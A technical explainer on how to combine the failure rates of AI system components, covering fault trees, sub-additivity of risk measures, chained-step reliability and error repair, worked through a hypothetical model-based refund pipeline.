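# Combining the failure risks of AI components: chains, couplings, layers and votes

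## Describing the system: components, failures and how they connect

Many AI systems consist of several parts that work on the same request. For example, one model reads a document, another decides what to do about it, a third writes the output, and perhaps a fourth checks the output before it goes out. Each part sometimes fails, and a developer can usually measure how often by testing it alone. But a customer or regulator wants to know how often the whole system fails. Working that out from the failure rates of the parts is an old problem in reliability engineering, which developed around missiles, aircraft and nuclear plants.

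A component is any part of the system with its own measurable failure rate, such as a call to a model, an agent (a model that uses tools over several steps to pursue a goal), a search tool, a filter or a human reviewer. Before calculating anything, the analyst has to define what counts as a failure, list the components and draw how they connect, because later calculations will not correct a mistake in these steps.

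### What counts as a failure

The natural unit for a model that sorts emails is failure on demand, the event that a component, or the whole system, gives an unacceptable result on one request. Hardware engineers use the same unit for a valve that must open on command. Early reliability figures were rates over time. Just after the First World War, as Høyland and Rausand recount in *A brief history of reliability* (1994), engineers compared one-, two- and four-engine aeroplanes by accidents per hour of flight. An hourly rate is of little use for the email model because the model does nothing until a request arrives, and then the result is either acceptable or not.

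"Unacceptable" needs a precise definition. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), which updates the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommends writing down the criteria for success first and then defining failure as not meeting them. In one of its examples, a cooling system needs two of its three pumps to start and run for 12 hours, so the system has failed once two pumps have failed to start or to keep running. A single mission can have several definitions of failure. For a crewed launcher, the event of interest may be loss of the vehicle, the crew or the mission, and the analysis will probably look different for each. NASA adds that analysts get the definition wrong "a surprising number of times", in cases where they never checked it with the person who had to use the result to make a decision.

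The methods below also treat each outcome as either a failure or not a failure. A refund that is a penny short must either count as a failure, just as a refund to a stranger does, or not count at all. An analyst who cares about the size of the damage needs to define several failure events or use a different measure of risk.

### Chains, backups and how to draw them

Components connect in two basic ways. In a series structure, or chain, the system fails if any one component fails. In a redundant structure, it fails only if several components fail on the same request. Voting is a form of redundancy. A k-of-n vote succeeds when at least k of its n components are right, so a majority vote among three models is a 2-of-3 vote.

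A reliability block diagram shows each component as a block between a start point and an end point, and the system works if a path of working blocks joins the two. Components in a chain appear one after another, while components that back each other up appear side by side.

To build a fault tree, the analyst puts the undesired event at the top (the "top event") and works backwards to its causes. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. A chain therefore becomes an OR gate over the component failures, and a set of backups becomes an AND gate. NASA advises analysts to "think small" and write down only the immediate causes of each event. For example, if no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are a blocked tap or no water reaching it, and a burst main appears several steps later.

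Software can convert either drawing into the other, but it can't choose the failure event, and the structure depends on that choice. In a NASA example, fuel reaches a motor through two parallel pipes, each with a block valve followed by a control valve. If failure means that no fuel arrives when the motor needs it, the two valves on each pipe form a chain, because either one stuck closed blocks that pipe. The pipes back each other up, because both must be blocked to starve the motor. If failure instead means that nobody can shut the flow off, the two valves on each pipe back each other up, because closing either one stops the flow through that pipe. The pipes now form a chain, because either one stuck open is enough to cause the failure.

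The drawing has an exact counterpart in algebra, the structure function. Let xᵢ be 1 if component i works on a given request and 0 if it fails, and let φ be 1 if the system works and 0 if it fails. The textbook appendix *Reliability Block Diagram (RDB)* has the standard forms:

- for a chain, φ = x₁ · x₂ · … · xₙ
- for backups where one working component is enough, φ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ)
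- for a k-of-n vote, φ = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ is at least k, and 0 otherwise

Mixed systems combine these. If component 1 leads into a pair, 2 and 3, that back each other up, then φ = x₁ · (1 − (1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)). The function sorts combinations of component outcomes into those where the system works and those where it fails, and doesn't yet involve probability. The statisticians Coolen and Maturi point out that m components have 2ᵐ combinations. That makes 16 for four components and more than a million for twenty, so in practice people rely on chains and backups instead of listing every combination by hand.

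### Independence, and where the product rule came from

The analyst needs probabilities to describe how often each combination occurs. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B among the cases where A occurs. Two events are independent if P(B | A) = P(B), meaning that knowing whether A occurred doesn't change the probability of B. P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) if and only if A and B are independent.

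Suppose testers run two filters on the same 1,000 harmful messages, and each filter misses 100 of them. The joint outcomes could look like either of these columns:

| Outcome | Independent misses | Clustered misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters catch the message | 810 | 860 |
| Only filter 1 misses it | 90 | 40 |
| Only filter 2 misses it | 90 | 40 |
| Both miss it | 10 | 60 |

Each filter has a 10% miss rate in both columns. Of the 100 messages that filter 1 misses, filter 2 also misses 10 if the misses are independent and 60 if they cluster, so the conditional probability that filter 2 misses is 10% or 60%. The two separate miss rates are not enough to tell which case applies. Multiplying them (the independence product) gives a joint miss rate of 1%, which is correct if the misses are independent but only a sixth of the true 6% if they cluster.

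The practice of multiplying component reliabilities goes back to the V-1, the German flying bomb of the Second World War. According to Høyland and Rausand, the first ten missiles reportedly all failed, some on the launching pad and others by falling into the English Channel, although the builders had been careful to use good parts. They credit Robert Lusser, a consultant on the project, with explaining that if a system needs all of its components, its reliability is the product of theirs, and the product of many numbers slightly below one can be small. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) instead traces the idea to Eric Pieruschka, who reasoned that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. The formula is nonetheless called "Lusser's law". It assumes that components fail independently,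 and how well it fits chains of AI components has to be measured.

Multiplying probabilities gives the wrong answer if one component appears twice in the diagram, even when the components are independent. *Reliability Block Diagram (RDB)* works through the mixed system above with a first component that works 99% of the time and a parallel pair that each work 90% of the time, so the system works 98.01% of the time. Redrawing it as two complete routes, 1 then 2 and 1 then 3, and treating the four blocks as separate components raises the answer to 98.81%. The apparent failure rate drops from 1.99% to 1.19% because the calculation includes a spare for component 1 that does not exist. In the algebra, the mistake shows up as x₁². Since x₁ can only be 0 or 1, x₁² equals x₁, so the analyst has to multiply out the brackets and remove the exponents before putting in any probabilities.

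### How AI components differ from valves

A valve sticks mostly because of its own condition, such as corrosion or a bad part, whereas a model's failures depend heavily on what the request contains, with some randomness. A 4% failure rate therefore applies to a model on a particular set of requests. If the operating mix (the proportions of easy, hard and unusual requests) shifts, the rate shifts too, even if the model hasn't changed. Components can also fail together, because a request that is hard for one is often hard for the next.

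It can also be unclear how many parts a system has. SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, uses the example of an exam candidate who brings two pocket calculators of the same design. The spare helps if a battery dies, but not if the design has an error, because both calculators will get the same calculation wrong. Similarly, a system with five "agents" may contain five prompts and one model, so a flaw in the model could affect all five. A diagram can still show the agents as five blocks, but treating their failures as independent requires evidence.

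When a language model misreads an invoice, it still outputs a date and an amount, so the next component accepts them. A pump that fails to start, by contrast, leaves a gauge at zero. NASA's distinction between a fault and a failure helps analysts count such errors correctly. If a drawbridge rises at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the command, the raised bridge is a fault caused by the attendant, but the bridge has not failed, because it responded to the command as it should. Similarly, a component that correctly processes a wrong input has not failed, and an analyst who records a failure for both that component and the one that produced the input counts the same error twice.

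### A refund system

A hypothetical company uses models to handle refunds. Stage A reads the customer's message and turns it into a record of the order number, item, reason and amount. Stage B applies the refund policy to that record to determine what the company owes. Stage C writes the payment order. A reviewer model then compares the payment order with the original message. If the reviewer flags a fault, a clerk corrects the payment order. Otherwise, the company sends the payment.

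| Component | Task | Isolated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stage A | Reads the request | 4% of requests |
| Stage B | Applies the policy | 3% of requests |
| Stage C | Writes the payment order | 2% of requests |
| Reviewer | Checks the finished order | Misses 20% of planted faults |

An isolated failure rate is the rate testers find when they run a component alone, on inputs they chose. Testers measured stage B's 3% on correct records and stage C's 2% on correct decisions. Unlike the other rates, the reviewer's 20% is a share of faulty orders, and testers had planted the faults.

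Let failure mean that a payment order goes out with at least one wrong field. The top event then sits above an AND gate whose two inputs are that the order contains a wrong field and that the reviewer misses it. The wrong-field event sits above an OR gate whose inputs are failures of stages A, B and C. In the block diagram, the three stages are in series and the reviewer is in parallel with the whole series, even though it works after stage C, because the diagram shows the logic of failure, which need not match the route of the data. The structure function is φ = 1 − (1 − x_A · x_B · x_C)(1 − x_R), where x_R = 1 means that the reviewer would catch the fault. This assumes that the clerk always repairs a flagged order and that two errors never cancel out.

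The top event here occurs only if a stage and the reviewer both fail. Engineers call this pair of failures a minimal cut set, meaning a combination just sufficient to cause the top event. NASA treats a cut set of similar components as a warning that one shared weakness could defeat the redundancy, so it matters whether the reviewer runs on the same model as the stages.

Suppose instead that only a wrong amount counts as failure, and that stage B looks up the price in the company's order database and overrides whatever amount stage A read. A misread amount then causes a failure only if the lookup also fails, so that part of the tree changes from an OR gate to an AND gate. A misread order number is still enough on its own to make the amount wrong, because the lookup then fetches the price of another order. Stage B now needs two boxes, one for the lookup and one for the policy. A garbled payment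 reference from stage C no longer belongs in the tree. The rates in the table no longer fit either, because stage A's 4% covers every misread field, and the company would have to test again to learn how often stage A misreads the amount.

The tree changes again if a manager wants refunds to go out correctly without any help from a clerk. A fault that the reviewer catches then still counts as a failure, and so does a false alarm over a good order, which makes the reviewer another possible source of failure rather than a backup. The rates in the table fit the "any wrong field" definition, and this report uses that definition of failure for the refund system from here on.

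## Choosing a risk measure and testing whether it adds up

The three stages of the refund system fail on 4%, 3% and 2% of requests when testers run them alone. These rates add up to 9%, and the analyst needs to know whether the whole system could do worse than that. Risk is sub-additive if the system's risk is at most the sum of its components' risks, and super-additive if it is more. Before applying either term, the analyst has to choose a risk measure, which is a rule for turning the possible losses and their probabilities into a single number. The same two components can have a combined risk below the sum by one measure, equal to it by another and above it by a third.

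The probability of any failure measures how often something goes wrong, regardless of severity. Expected loss is the average loss per request, which matters most to a company that handles many requests and can absorb any single error. Tail loss measures the losses in the worst few per cent of requests, which matter to anyone whom one very bad error could ruin.

### The probability of any failure

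Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound, says that the probability of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the separate probabilities. Let N be the number of components that fail on a request, and let F be 1 if at least one fails and 0 otherwise. The proof takes two lines:

- On every request F ≤ N, because F is 0 when N is 0, and F is 1 when N is 1 or more.
- Averaging over requests gives P(at least one fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, where pᵢ is the failure rate of component i.

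On 1,000 refund requests, the three stages make 40 + 30 + 20 = 90 errors. At most 90 requests are therefore handled wrongly, and fewer if some contain more than one error. If stage A also misread every request that stage B or stage C gets wrong, only 40 are handled wrongly. The proof doesn't assume that errors are independent, so the overall failure rate is at most 9% however the errors cluster, provided that the stages fail at those rates inside the system.

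The sum is exact when no two of the events can happen on the same request. An analyst can ensure this by assigning each faulty order only to the first stage that went wrong. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides permanent disasters for humanity into those that involve a civilisation-wide catastrophe and those that don't, and adds the two probabilities. The addition is exact even if both groups have the same causes, because no outcome falls into both.

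### Expected loss

Suppose each stage error costs the company £10 to put right. The 90 errors in 1,000 requests then cost £900, or 90p per request. Clustering changes how many customers have a faulty order, but it doesn't change the £900. In general, E[L₁ + L₂] = E[L₁] + E[L₂], where E stands for the average over requests and L₁ and L₂ are the losses from two components. Again, the losses don't have to be independent, because the total loss on every request is the sum of the two.

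Adding the components' expected losses gives the expected total loss only if the total loss is the sum of the losses charged to each component. Suppose stages A and B both make a mistake on the same order, and the company sends £80 to the wrong person. An analyst who charges £80 to each stage will report a loss of £160, twice the real loss. To avoid double counting, the analyst has to divide each loss among the components so that the shares add up to what the company lost. Otherwise the sum of the expected losses is only an upper limit on the expected total loss.

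Expected loss also treats very different risks as equal. A 4% chance of losing £100 has the same expected loss, £4, as a 1 in 25,000 chance of losing £100,000.

### How a whole can exceed the sum of its parts

Given these two results, a system's risk can exceed the sum of its components' risks only if that sum is wrong, the system's loss is greater than the sum of the components' losses, or the risk measure can rate combined losses above the total of their separate risks.

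The list of components may leave out some failure events. Suppose stage A writes dates with the day first and stage B reads them with the month first. Each stage passes its own test, but the system applies the refund policy to the wrong date. Neither stage's failure rate includes this error, so the 9% doesn't cover it. Once the analyst adds the hand-off to the list with its own failure rate, Boole's inequality holds again. A later section covers measurements of such failures.

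Components may also fail more often in the system than in isolation. Testers measured stage B's 3% on clean records, but stage A may produce correct records that are harder to use. If stage B fails on 7% of the records it receives in service, the ceiling rises from 4% + 3% + 2% = 9% to 4% + 7% + 2% = 13%, so the system's failure rate can exceed 9%.

Two failures together can cause more damage than the sum of what each causes alone. If the company pays the right customer £8,000 instead of £80, it can probably get the money back, and if it sends £80 to a stranger, the loss is small. But £8,000 sent to a stranger may be gone for good. The expected loss then has an extra term, the additional damage multiplied by the probability that both errors occur on the same order. Dependence between the errors changes that probability, so it now affects the expected loss.

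If the components and losses are not the problem, the remaining possibility is that the measure itself can put the system's risk above the sum of its components' risks. Such a measure is usually a quantile.

### When a quantile exceeds the sum

The 95% value-at-risk is the smallest amount that losses do not exceed on at least 95% of requests. Suppose two components fail independently, each with probability 4%, and each failure costs £100.

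| Loss on one request | One component | Both components together |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 96% | 92.16% |
| £100 | 4% | 7.68% |
| £200 | – | 0.16% |

Each component loses nothing on 96% of requests, so its 95% value-at-risk is £0. The pair loses nothing on only 92.16% of requests, so its value-at-risk is £100. This exceeds the £0 sum for the two components, even though they don't affect each other. The reason is that a 95% value-at-risk ignores losses with a total probability of 5% or less. One component's 4% chance of loss is below that cutoff, but the pair's 7.84% chance is above it. At a 97% level, each component has a value-at-risk of £100 and so does the pair, which is less than the £200 sum.

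Expected shortfall avoids this by averaging the losses over the worst 5% of requests. For one component, the worst 5% consists of the 4% of requests that cost £100 and another 1% that cost nothing, so the average is £80. For the pair, it consists of the 0.16% that cost £200 and another 4.84% that cost £100:

(0.16 × £200 + 4.84 × £100) / 5 = £103.20

That is more than £80 but well below the sum of £160. *Seven Proofs for the Subadditivity of Expected Shortfall* (Embrechts and Wang, 2015) gives several proofs that, by this measure, the risk of the whole can never exceed the sum of the separate risks. One of them is easy to follow with 1,000 equally likely requests. Take the 50 on which the pair's total loss is highest. Neither component's losses on those 50 requests can add up to more than its losses on its own 50 worst requests. The pair's average over its worst 50 is therefore at most the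 sum of the two separate averages, however the failures depend on each other.

A common shortcut for expected shortfall, the average loss given that the loss is at least the value-at-risk, gives the wrong answer here. The web page *Compositional Risk Measures*, which collects mathematics for combining the risks of AI components, uses it as the definition. The shortcut agrees with the definition used above when losses vary smoothly. But a single component in the example has a value-at-risk of £0, and every request loses at least £0, so the shortcut averages over all requests and gives £4. For the pair it gives about £102, far above the sum of £8. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that the shortcut is not sub-additive in general when losses come in jumps. Their own definition, like the calculation above, counts only as much of the borderline outcome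 as is needed to fill the worst 5%. Failures on demand nearly always produce jumps, so anyone who takes a formula from finance should check which definition it uses.

### Coherence, and the case against assuming it

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". Writing ρ for the measure and counting losses as positive numbers, they are:

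- monotonicity: if X is never larger than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y)
- translation invariance: adding a certain loss c adds c to the risk, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c
- positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by λ ≥ 0 multiplies the risk by λ, so ρ(λX) = λρ(X)
- sub-additivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y)

Expected loss and expected shortfall have all four properties. Value-at-risk lacks only subadditivity. The probability of at least one failure isn't coherent either, since it stays the same when every loss doubles, but by Boole's inequality it is never more than the sum of the components' failure probabilities.

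Some experts regard coherence as essential. Acerbi and Tasche write in *Expected Shortfall* that talk of non-coherent risk measures is "as useless and dangerous" as talk of non-coherent measures of temperature. Others object to sub-additivity in particular. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2008) showed in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* that a sub-additive rule for setting the capital an insurer or bank must hold can increase the risk of a shortfall when two firms merge.

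The two components above show how that can happen. If their owners each hold a reserve equal to the expected shortfall, £80, they have £160 between them. If they merge, the same rule requires only £103.20. When both components fail on one request, the £200 loss then exceeds the reserve by £96.80, compared with £40 before the merger. But the merged reserve covers any single failure in full, which the separate reserves didn't. Whether the merger is an improvement depends on how much worse a large shortfall is than a small one. Dhaene and colleagues therefore add a condition to protect the regulator, and find that value-at-risk, which fails the sub-additivity test, satisfies this condition at a suitable confidence level.

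For AI systems, the more pressing objection is that combining components can create harm that neither would cause alone. *Compositional Risk Measures* warns that sub-additivity "must reflect reality" and suggests modifying coherent measures if combined AI systems produce new risks. The warning is right, but changing the measure is the wrong response. Let X and Y be the losses that the two components cause in isolation, and let Z be the extra loss from using them together. The system loses X + Y + Z. Its expected shortfall can exceed the sum of the expected shortfalls of X and Y without violating sub-additivity, which only requires that it not exceed the sum for X, Y and Z. Expected shortfall will include the extra harm if the analyst calculates it from the losses of the whole system, but coherence is no reason to trust a sum that leaves out Z.

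### Splitting a risk budget

Boole's inequality also provides a safe way to combine quantiles. In *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (ICLR 2026), Shabadi and Alur (2025) use it to choose between possible chains of agents. They define a chain's loss as the largest loss of any agent in it, rather than the sum. For example, if different controllers fly a drone through two rooms, the loss might measure how close the drone came to an obstacle, and a near miss in one room doesn't add to a near miss in the other.

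The analyst starts with a total risk budget α, say 5%, and divides it among the agents. For each agent, the analyst finds the smallest loss that the agent exceeds no more often than its share allows. The largest of these losses is the limit for the chain. The probability that some agent exceeds the limit is at most the sum of the shares, 5%, however the agents' losses depend on one another. In the quantile example, each of the two components gets 2.5%. Since each loses £100 on 4% of requests, its quantile at that level is £100, and so is the limit for the pair. Giving each component the full 5% would set the limit at £0, which the pair exceeds on 7.84% of requests.

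The same idea works for failure rates. If the refund company will tolerate 5% faulty orders before review, it can allow stage A 2%, stage B 2% and stage C 1%. As long as each stage stays within its allowance in service, the total can't exceed 5%. At present, all three stages would exceed their allowances.

An even split is often wasteful, so Shabadi and Alur search for the best split, building up the chain one agent at a time. They tested the method on simulated control tasks, including one in which eight agents in a row steered a point through a grid of rooms. The total budget there was 10%, and the agents' shares ranged from zero to 2.3%. Across the tasks, the method picked the same chains as a slower search that tried every chain, and its quantiles were within a couple of percentage points of the target. These tests are better evidence of accuracy than the paper's formal guarantee, which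 has to allow for sampling error. For the eight-agent chain with 10,000 samples, the formula in their proof gives an allowance of about 24 percentage points at 95% confidence, more than twice the whole budget.

If the agents' losses are independent, the budget overstates the true probability by at most α²/2, or half a percentage point for a budget of 10%. For the refund stages, the ceiling is 9%, and independence would give 8.74%. The gap grows when losses tend to occur on the same requests. If eight agents with equal shares of a 10% budget always do badly on the same requests, the limit fails on 1.25% of requests instead of 10%. The budget is still safe but far too cautious, and the company might reject a chain that was good enough.

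Shabadi and Alur checked this with artificial losses, each mixing a shared random number with a private one. The estimates remained reasonable up to a "correlation level" of 0.5 and broke down at 1. This level is the weight on the shared number. The correlation between two losses is the square of that weight, so a level of 0.5 means a correlation of only 0.25. Shabadi and Alur argue that independence is a fair assumption when losses measure behaviour, such as safety, rather than success at the task. Their benchmarks used separately trained controllers, so they don't show whether the argument holds for several agents that run on one language model.

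### Do common causes make risk super-additive?

*Compositional Risk Measures* lists "common-cause failures" as the case in which total risk exceeds the sum of the component risks. A common cause is one condition, such as a shared model, that makes several components fail on the same request. In the earlier example of two filters, clustering raised the rate at which both missed a message from 1% to 6%, but that is still below the 10% miss rate of either filter alone and the 20% sum of the two. Clustering also lowered the share of messages that at least one filter missed, from 19% to 14%.

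So common causes push the probability of joint failure above the product of the separate rates. Super-additivity is a comparison with their sum. The two £100 components show the effect on each measure if a common cause is so strong that they always fail together:

| Measure | Sum of the two parts | Pair, independent | Pair, always failing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any failure | 8% | 7.84% | 4% |
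| Expected loss | £8 | £8 | £8 |
| 95% value-at-risk | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| 95% expected shortfall | £160 | £103.20 | £160 |

The common cause raises expected shortfall by more than half, but only up to the sum of the components' separate values. The pair loses the benefit of having failures on different requests. Value-at-risk is above the sum when the components are independent and equal to it when they always fail together, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

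The claim is true of variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variance of two losses combined exceeds the sum of their variances whenever the losses are positively correlated. The claim can also be true of expected loss if failures do more damage together than they would separately, for instance because they overwhelm the clerk who corrects them. In that case the analyst should estimate the extra damage directly, since the common cause only determines how often the failures coincide.

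A redundant system depends on its components not failing together, so the important comparison is with the product of their individual failure rates. When failures cluster in a chain, they lower its failure rate instead.

### The rules and what they assume

Much confusion comes from using one letter for both risk and reliability. *Compositional Risk Measures*, for example, writes series reliability as a product of the same Rᵢ that it uses for risks elsewhere in the table. If the stages of a chain fail independently, the chain's reliability is the product of their success rates. Multiplying the failure rates of the three refund stages instead gives 0.0024%, the probability that all three fail on the same request. The probability that at least one fails is 8.74%, more than 3,000 times higher.

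In the table below, pᵢ is the failure rate of component i. The k-of-n formula adds up the probabilities that exactly j components are correct, for each j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j components out of n. Its example is a 2-of-3 vote among components that each fail on 10% of requests.

| Rule | Event or quantity | Formula | Assumption | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
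| Additive, as a ceiling | At least one component fails | At most p₁ + … + pₙ | Complete list of failure events; any dependence | Refund stages: at most 9% |
| Additive, exact | At least one component fails | p₁ + … + pₙ | No two fail on the same request | Refund stages: 9% |
| Additive, expected loss | Average total loss | E[L₁] + … + E[Lₙ] | Losses add up without double counting; any dependence | Refund errors at £10 each: 90p per request |
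| Multiplicative in success | At least one component fails | 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ) | Independent failures | Refund stages: 8.74% |
| Multiplicative in failure | Every component fails | p₁ × … × pₙ | Independent failures | Two filters: 1% |
| k-of-n vote | At least k components are right | Sum over j from k to n of C(n, j)(1 − p)ʲpⁿ⁻ʲ | Independent failures at the same rate p | 2-of-3 vote: right on 97.2%, fails on 2.8% |

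## Chained steps: when to multiply reliabilities

Multiplying the success rates of the three refund stages gave a failure rate of 8.74% before review, assuming the stages fail independently. The exact formula for a chain doesn't need that assumption, and it shows what the analyst has to measure and what each shortcut leaves out.

### The chain rule and its shortcuts

Let Sᵢ be the event that step i succeeds. By the definition of conditional probability, P(S₁ and S₂) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁). Treating "S₁ and S₂" as one event and adding a third step brings in another factor, P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂), and so on up to step n:

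P(all n steps succeed) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁ and … and Sₙ₋₁)

The chain rule of probability gives a chain's reliability as the product of its steps' success rates, each measured on the requests where every earlier step succeeded. Of 10,000 refund requests, stage A reads 9,600 correctly. Stage B gets 97% of those right, which leaves 9,312, and stage C gets 98% of those right, which leaves about 9,126. The other 874 requests, or 8.74%, result in orders that contain an error.

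To use the rule, the analyst:

1. lists the steps that the task requires and defines a correct result for each
2. estimates each step's success rate on requests where all earlier steps succeeded
3. multiplies these rates

The list of steps should come from the task, not from a log of what the agent did, because an agent takes extra steps when something goes wrong. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*).

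Data on the later steps of a long chain is also scarce. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, only 39% of requests reach the tenth step without an error. Testers can get more data by correcting the earlier errors by hand, but the corrected requests were too hard for an earlier step, so they may also be harder than average for the later ones.

If the steps succeed independently, each conditional rate equals the step's ordinary success rate pᵢ, and the formula becomes p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If every step also has the same rate p, the product is pⁿ. For example, a task of 100 steps at 99% each succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

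Setting pⁿ = s and solving for n gives n = ln(s) / ln(p), the number of steps a system can complete with probability s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a system can complete. A system has an even chance of completing about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 693 at 99.9%.

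Because of the same sensitivity, a small error in estimating p can greatly change the predicted success rate of a long chain. Suppose testers see 10 errors in 1,000 trials of a step. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the success rate over 100 steps could be anywhere from 16% to 61%. The same uncertainty would matter little in a chain of three steps.

### Easy and hard tasks

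Steps that differ in difficulty cause little trouble if the analyst multiplies their separate success rates. Suppose five steps always succeed and five succeed 90% of the time. The product is 0.9⁵ = 59.0%. Using the average rate of 95% for all ten steps gives 59.9%, which is slightly too high. When rates differ between steps of the same task, using the average always gives too high a result, because the product of n rates is never more than the nth power of their mean.

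Differences between tasks have the opposite effect, which can be large. Suppose that in half of the tasks every step always succeeds, and in the other half each step succeeds 90% of the time. The average rate per step is again 95%, but the success rate over ten steps is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 67%, while multiplying the average rate gives 60%. Over 50 steps, the success rate is 50%, while multiplying the average rate gives 8%.

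The chain rule still holds here, but its factors change from step to step. The first step succeeds on 95% of tasks. Runs on hard tasks fail more often, so after ten steps 74% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, and the next step succeeds 97.4% of the time. The system might therefore seem to improve as it runs, even though its success rate per step is constant on every task.

Real agents show a lot of this variation. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. Of the 2,286 pairings of a model with a task that had all three runs, 65% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time and 22.5% had mixed results. Overall, about 24% of these runs succeeded. If every pairing had had that same chance of success on each run, about 54% would have had mixed results and only 1.3% would have succeeded every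 time. So most of the variation lay between pairings, and a single p fitted to the whole benchmark would describe very few of them.

The remedy is to divide requests into groups of similar difficulty, apply the chain rule within each group and weight the results by each group's share of requests in operation. For the refund company, the groups might be messages that give an order number and messages that don't. If the same difficult messages cause errors at all three stages, the chain's failure rate will be below 8.74%.

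### When errors lead to more errors

Language models read their own earlier output, so a mistake can affect every later step. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it receives one word and must add that word's number to a running total and report the total. All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. If its success rate were constant, that result would imply a rate of about 95.5% per turn or lower.

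To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's history. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone lowered it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. With a clean history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not self-condition, even when the whole history was wrong. An analyst therefore can't assume that a given model self-conditions, or that a larger one doesn't.

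Lee looked for something similar in tool use. For each task, he defined the canonical path as the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A call to any other tool made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the path too, against a baseline of 18.1%. When a model both succeeded and failed at a task, its successful runs used a set of tools closer to the canonical path. The gap averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Lee could detect it only in the last part of the run.

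This is weaker evidence that errors cause further errors than Sinha and colleagues' experiment, because an unusual tool call need not be a mistake, and a sensible detour may take several such calls in a row. The clustering was nearly as strong in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7 points). Lee holds the model and the task fixed and argues that this makes the comparison causal, but he accepts that some other feature of a run could cause both the unusual calls and the failure. An early misunderstanding could do this. Wang and colleagues used Claude to trace 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the original fault, and found that it typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. An agent can act on a misunderstanding for a long time while still calling the usual tools.

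None of this changes the answer for a chain that fails at its first error, because the chain rule uses only success rates before anything has gone wrong. But self-conditioning can badly distort measurements of those rates. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right while its history is clean and 80% after its first error. It has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. An analyst who pools all the steps from many such runs will find an average accuracy of only 92%, because the pool includes steps taken after the first error. Using that average in the chain rule gives 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about a 0.02% chance of a perfect run.

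The same effect could explain two seemingly conflicting results in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026). A curve of the form pⁿ, which assumes a constant risk per step, fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of nine mostly older models and four kinds of synthetic task. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which Mittal takes to mean that the risk per step rises. If that average includes steps taken after an error, it would fall even with a constant risk of a first error. In the example above, it falls from 96% to 88%.

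*Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes a related mistake in explaining its results. Across 23,392 runs by ten models, it reports that success falls faster with task length than pⁿ predicts, and it attributes this to agents persisting in their errors. Persistence can stop an agent from recovering, but the pⁿ baseline already counts any run with an error as a failure, so persistence can't push success below it. Success can fall faster than pⁿ only if the risk of a first error rises during a run or the longer tasks have harder steps.

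### Repairing errors within a chain

So far, one error has been enough to ruin the result. Many agents check their work, and a repaired error is harmless. Let e be the chance of an error at a step, d the chance that a check notices it before the next step, and r the chance that the repair then works. An error survives with probability 1 − dr, so the whole chain succeeds with probability

(1 − e(1 − dr))ⁿ

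If e is 1%, d is 80% and r is 90%, the rate of surviving errors is 0.28% per step. The chance of completing 100 steps without a surviving error is then 76%, compared with 37% if no errors are corrected.

Checks also introduce errors. If f is the chance that a check turns a correct step into a wrong one, the success rate per step is (1 − e)(1 − f) + edr. With f at 0.5%, success over 100 steps drops back to 46%. If f is above about 0.73%, the chain is more reliable without the check.

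In the refund chain, suppose that a quarter of stage A's errors produce an order number that isn't in the database. Stage B could reject these and have stage A read the message again. If that works 80% of the time, stage A's error rate falls from 4% to 4% × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8) = 3.2%, and the chain's from 8.74% to 7.98%. The 80% has to be measured separately, because a model that misread a message once may well misread it the same way again.

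An agent can also find an error many steps later. Let g be the chance, at each step, that it repairs an error still standing, and let uₜ be the probability that everything is correct after t steps. Then uₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)uₜ + g(1 − uₜ), and starting from a correct state this gives

uₙ = π + (1 − π)(1 − e − g)ⁿ, where π = g / (e + g)

With e at 1% and g at 10%, the chance of success levels off at 91% as the task gets longer. If g is zero, the formula reduces to (1 − e)ⁿ.

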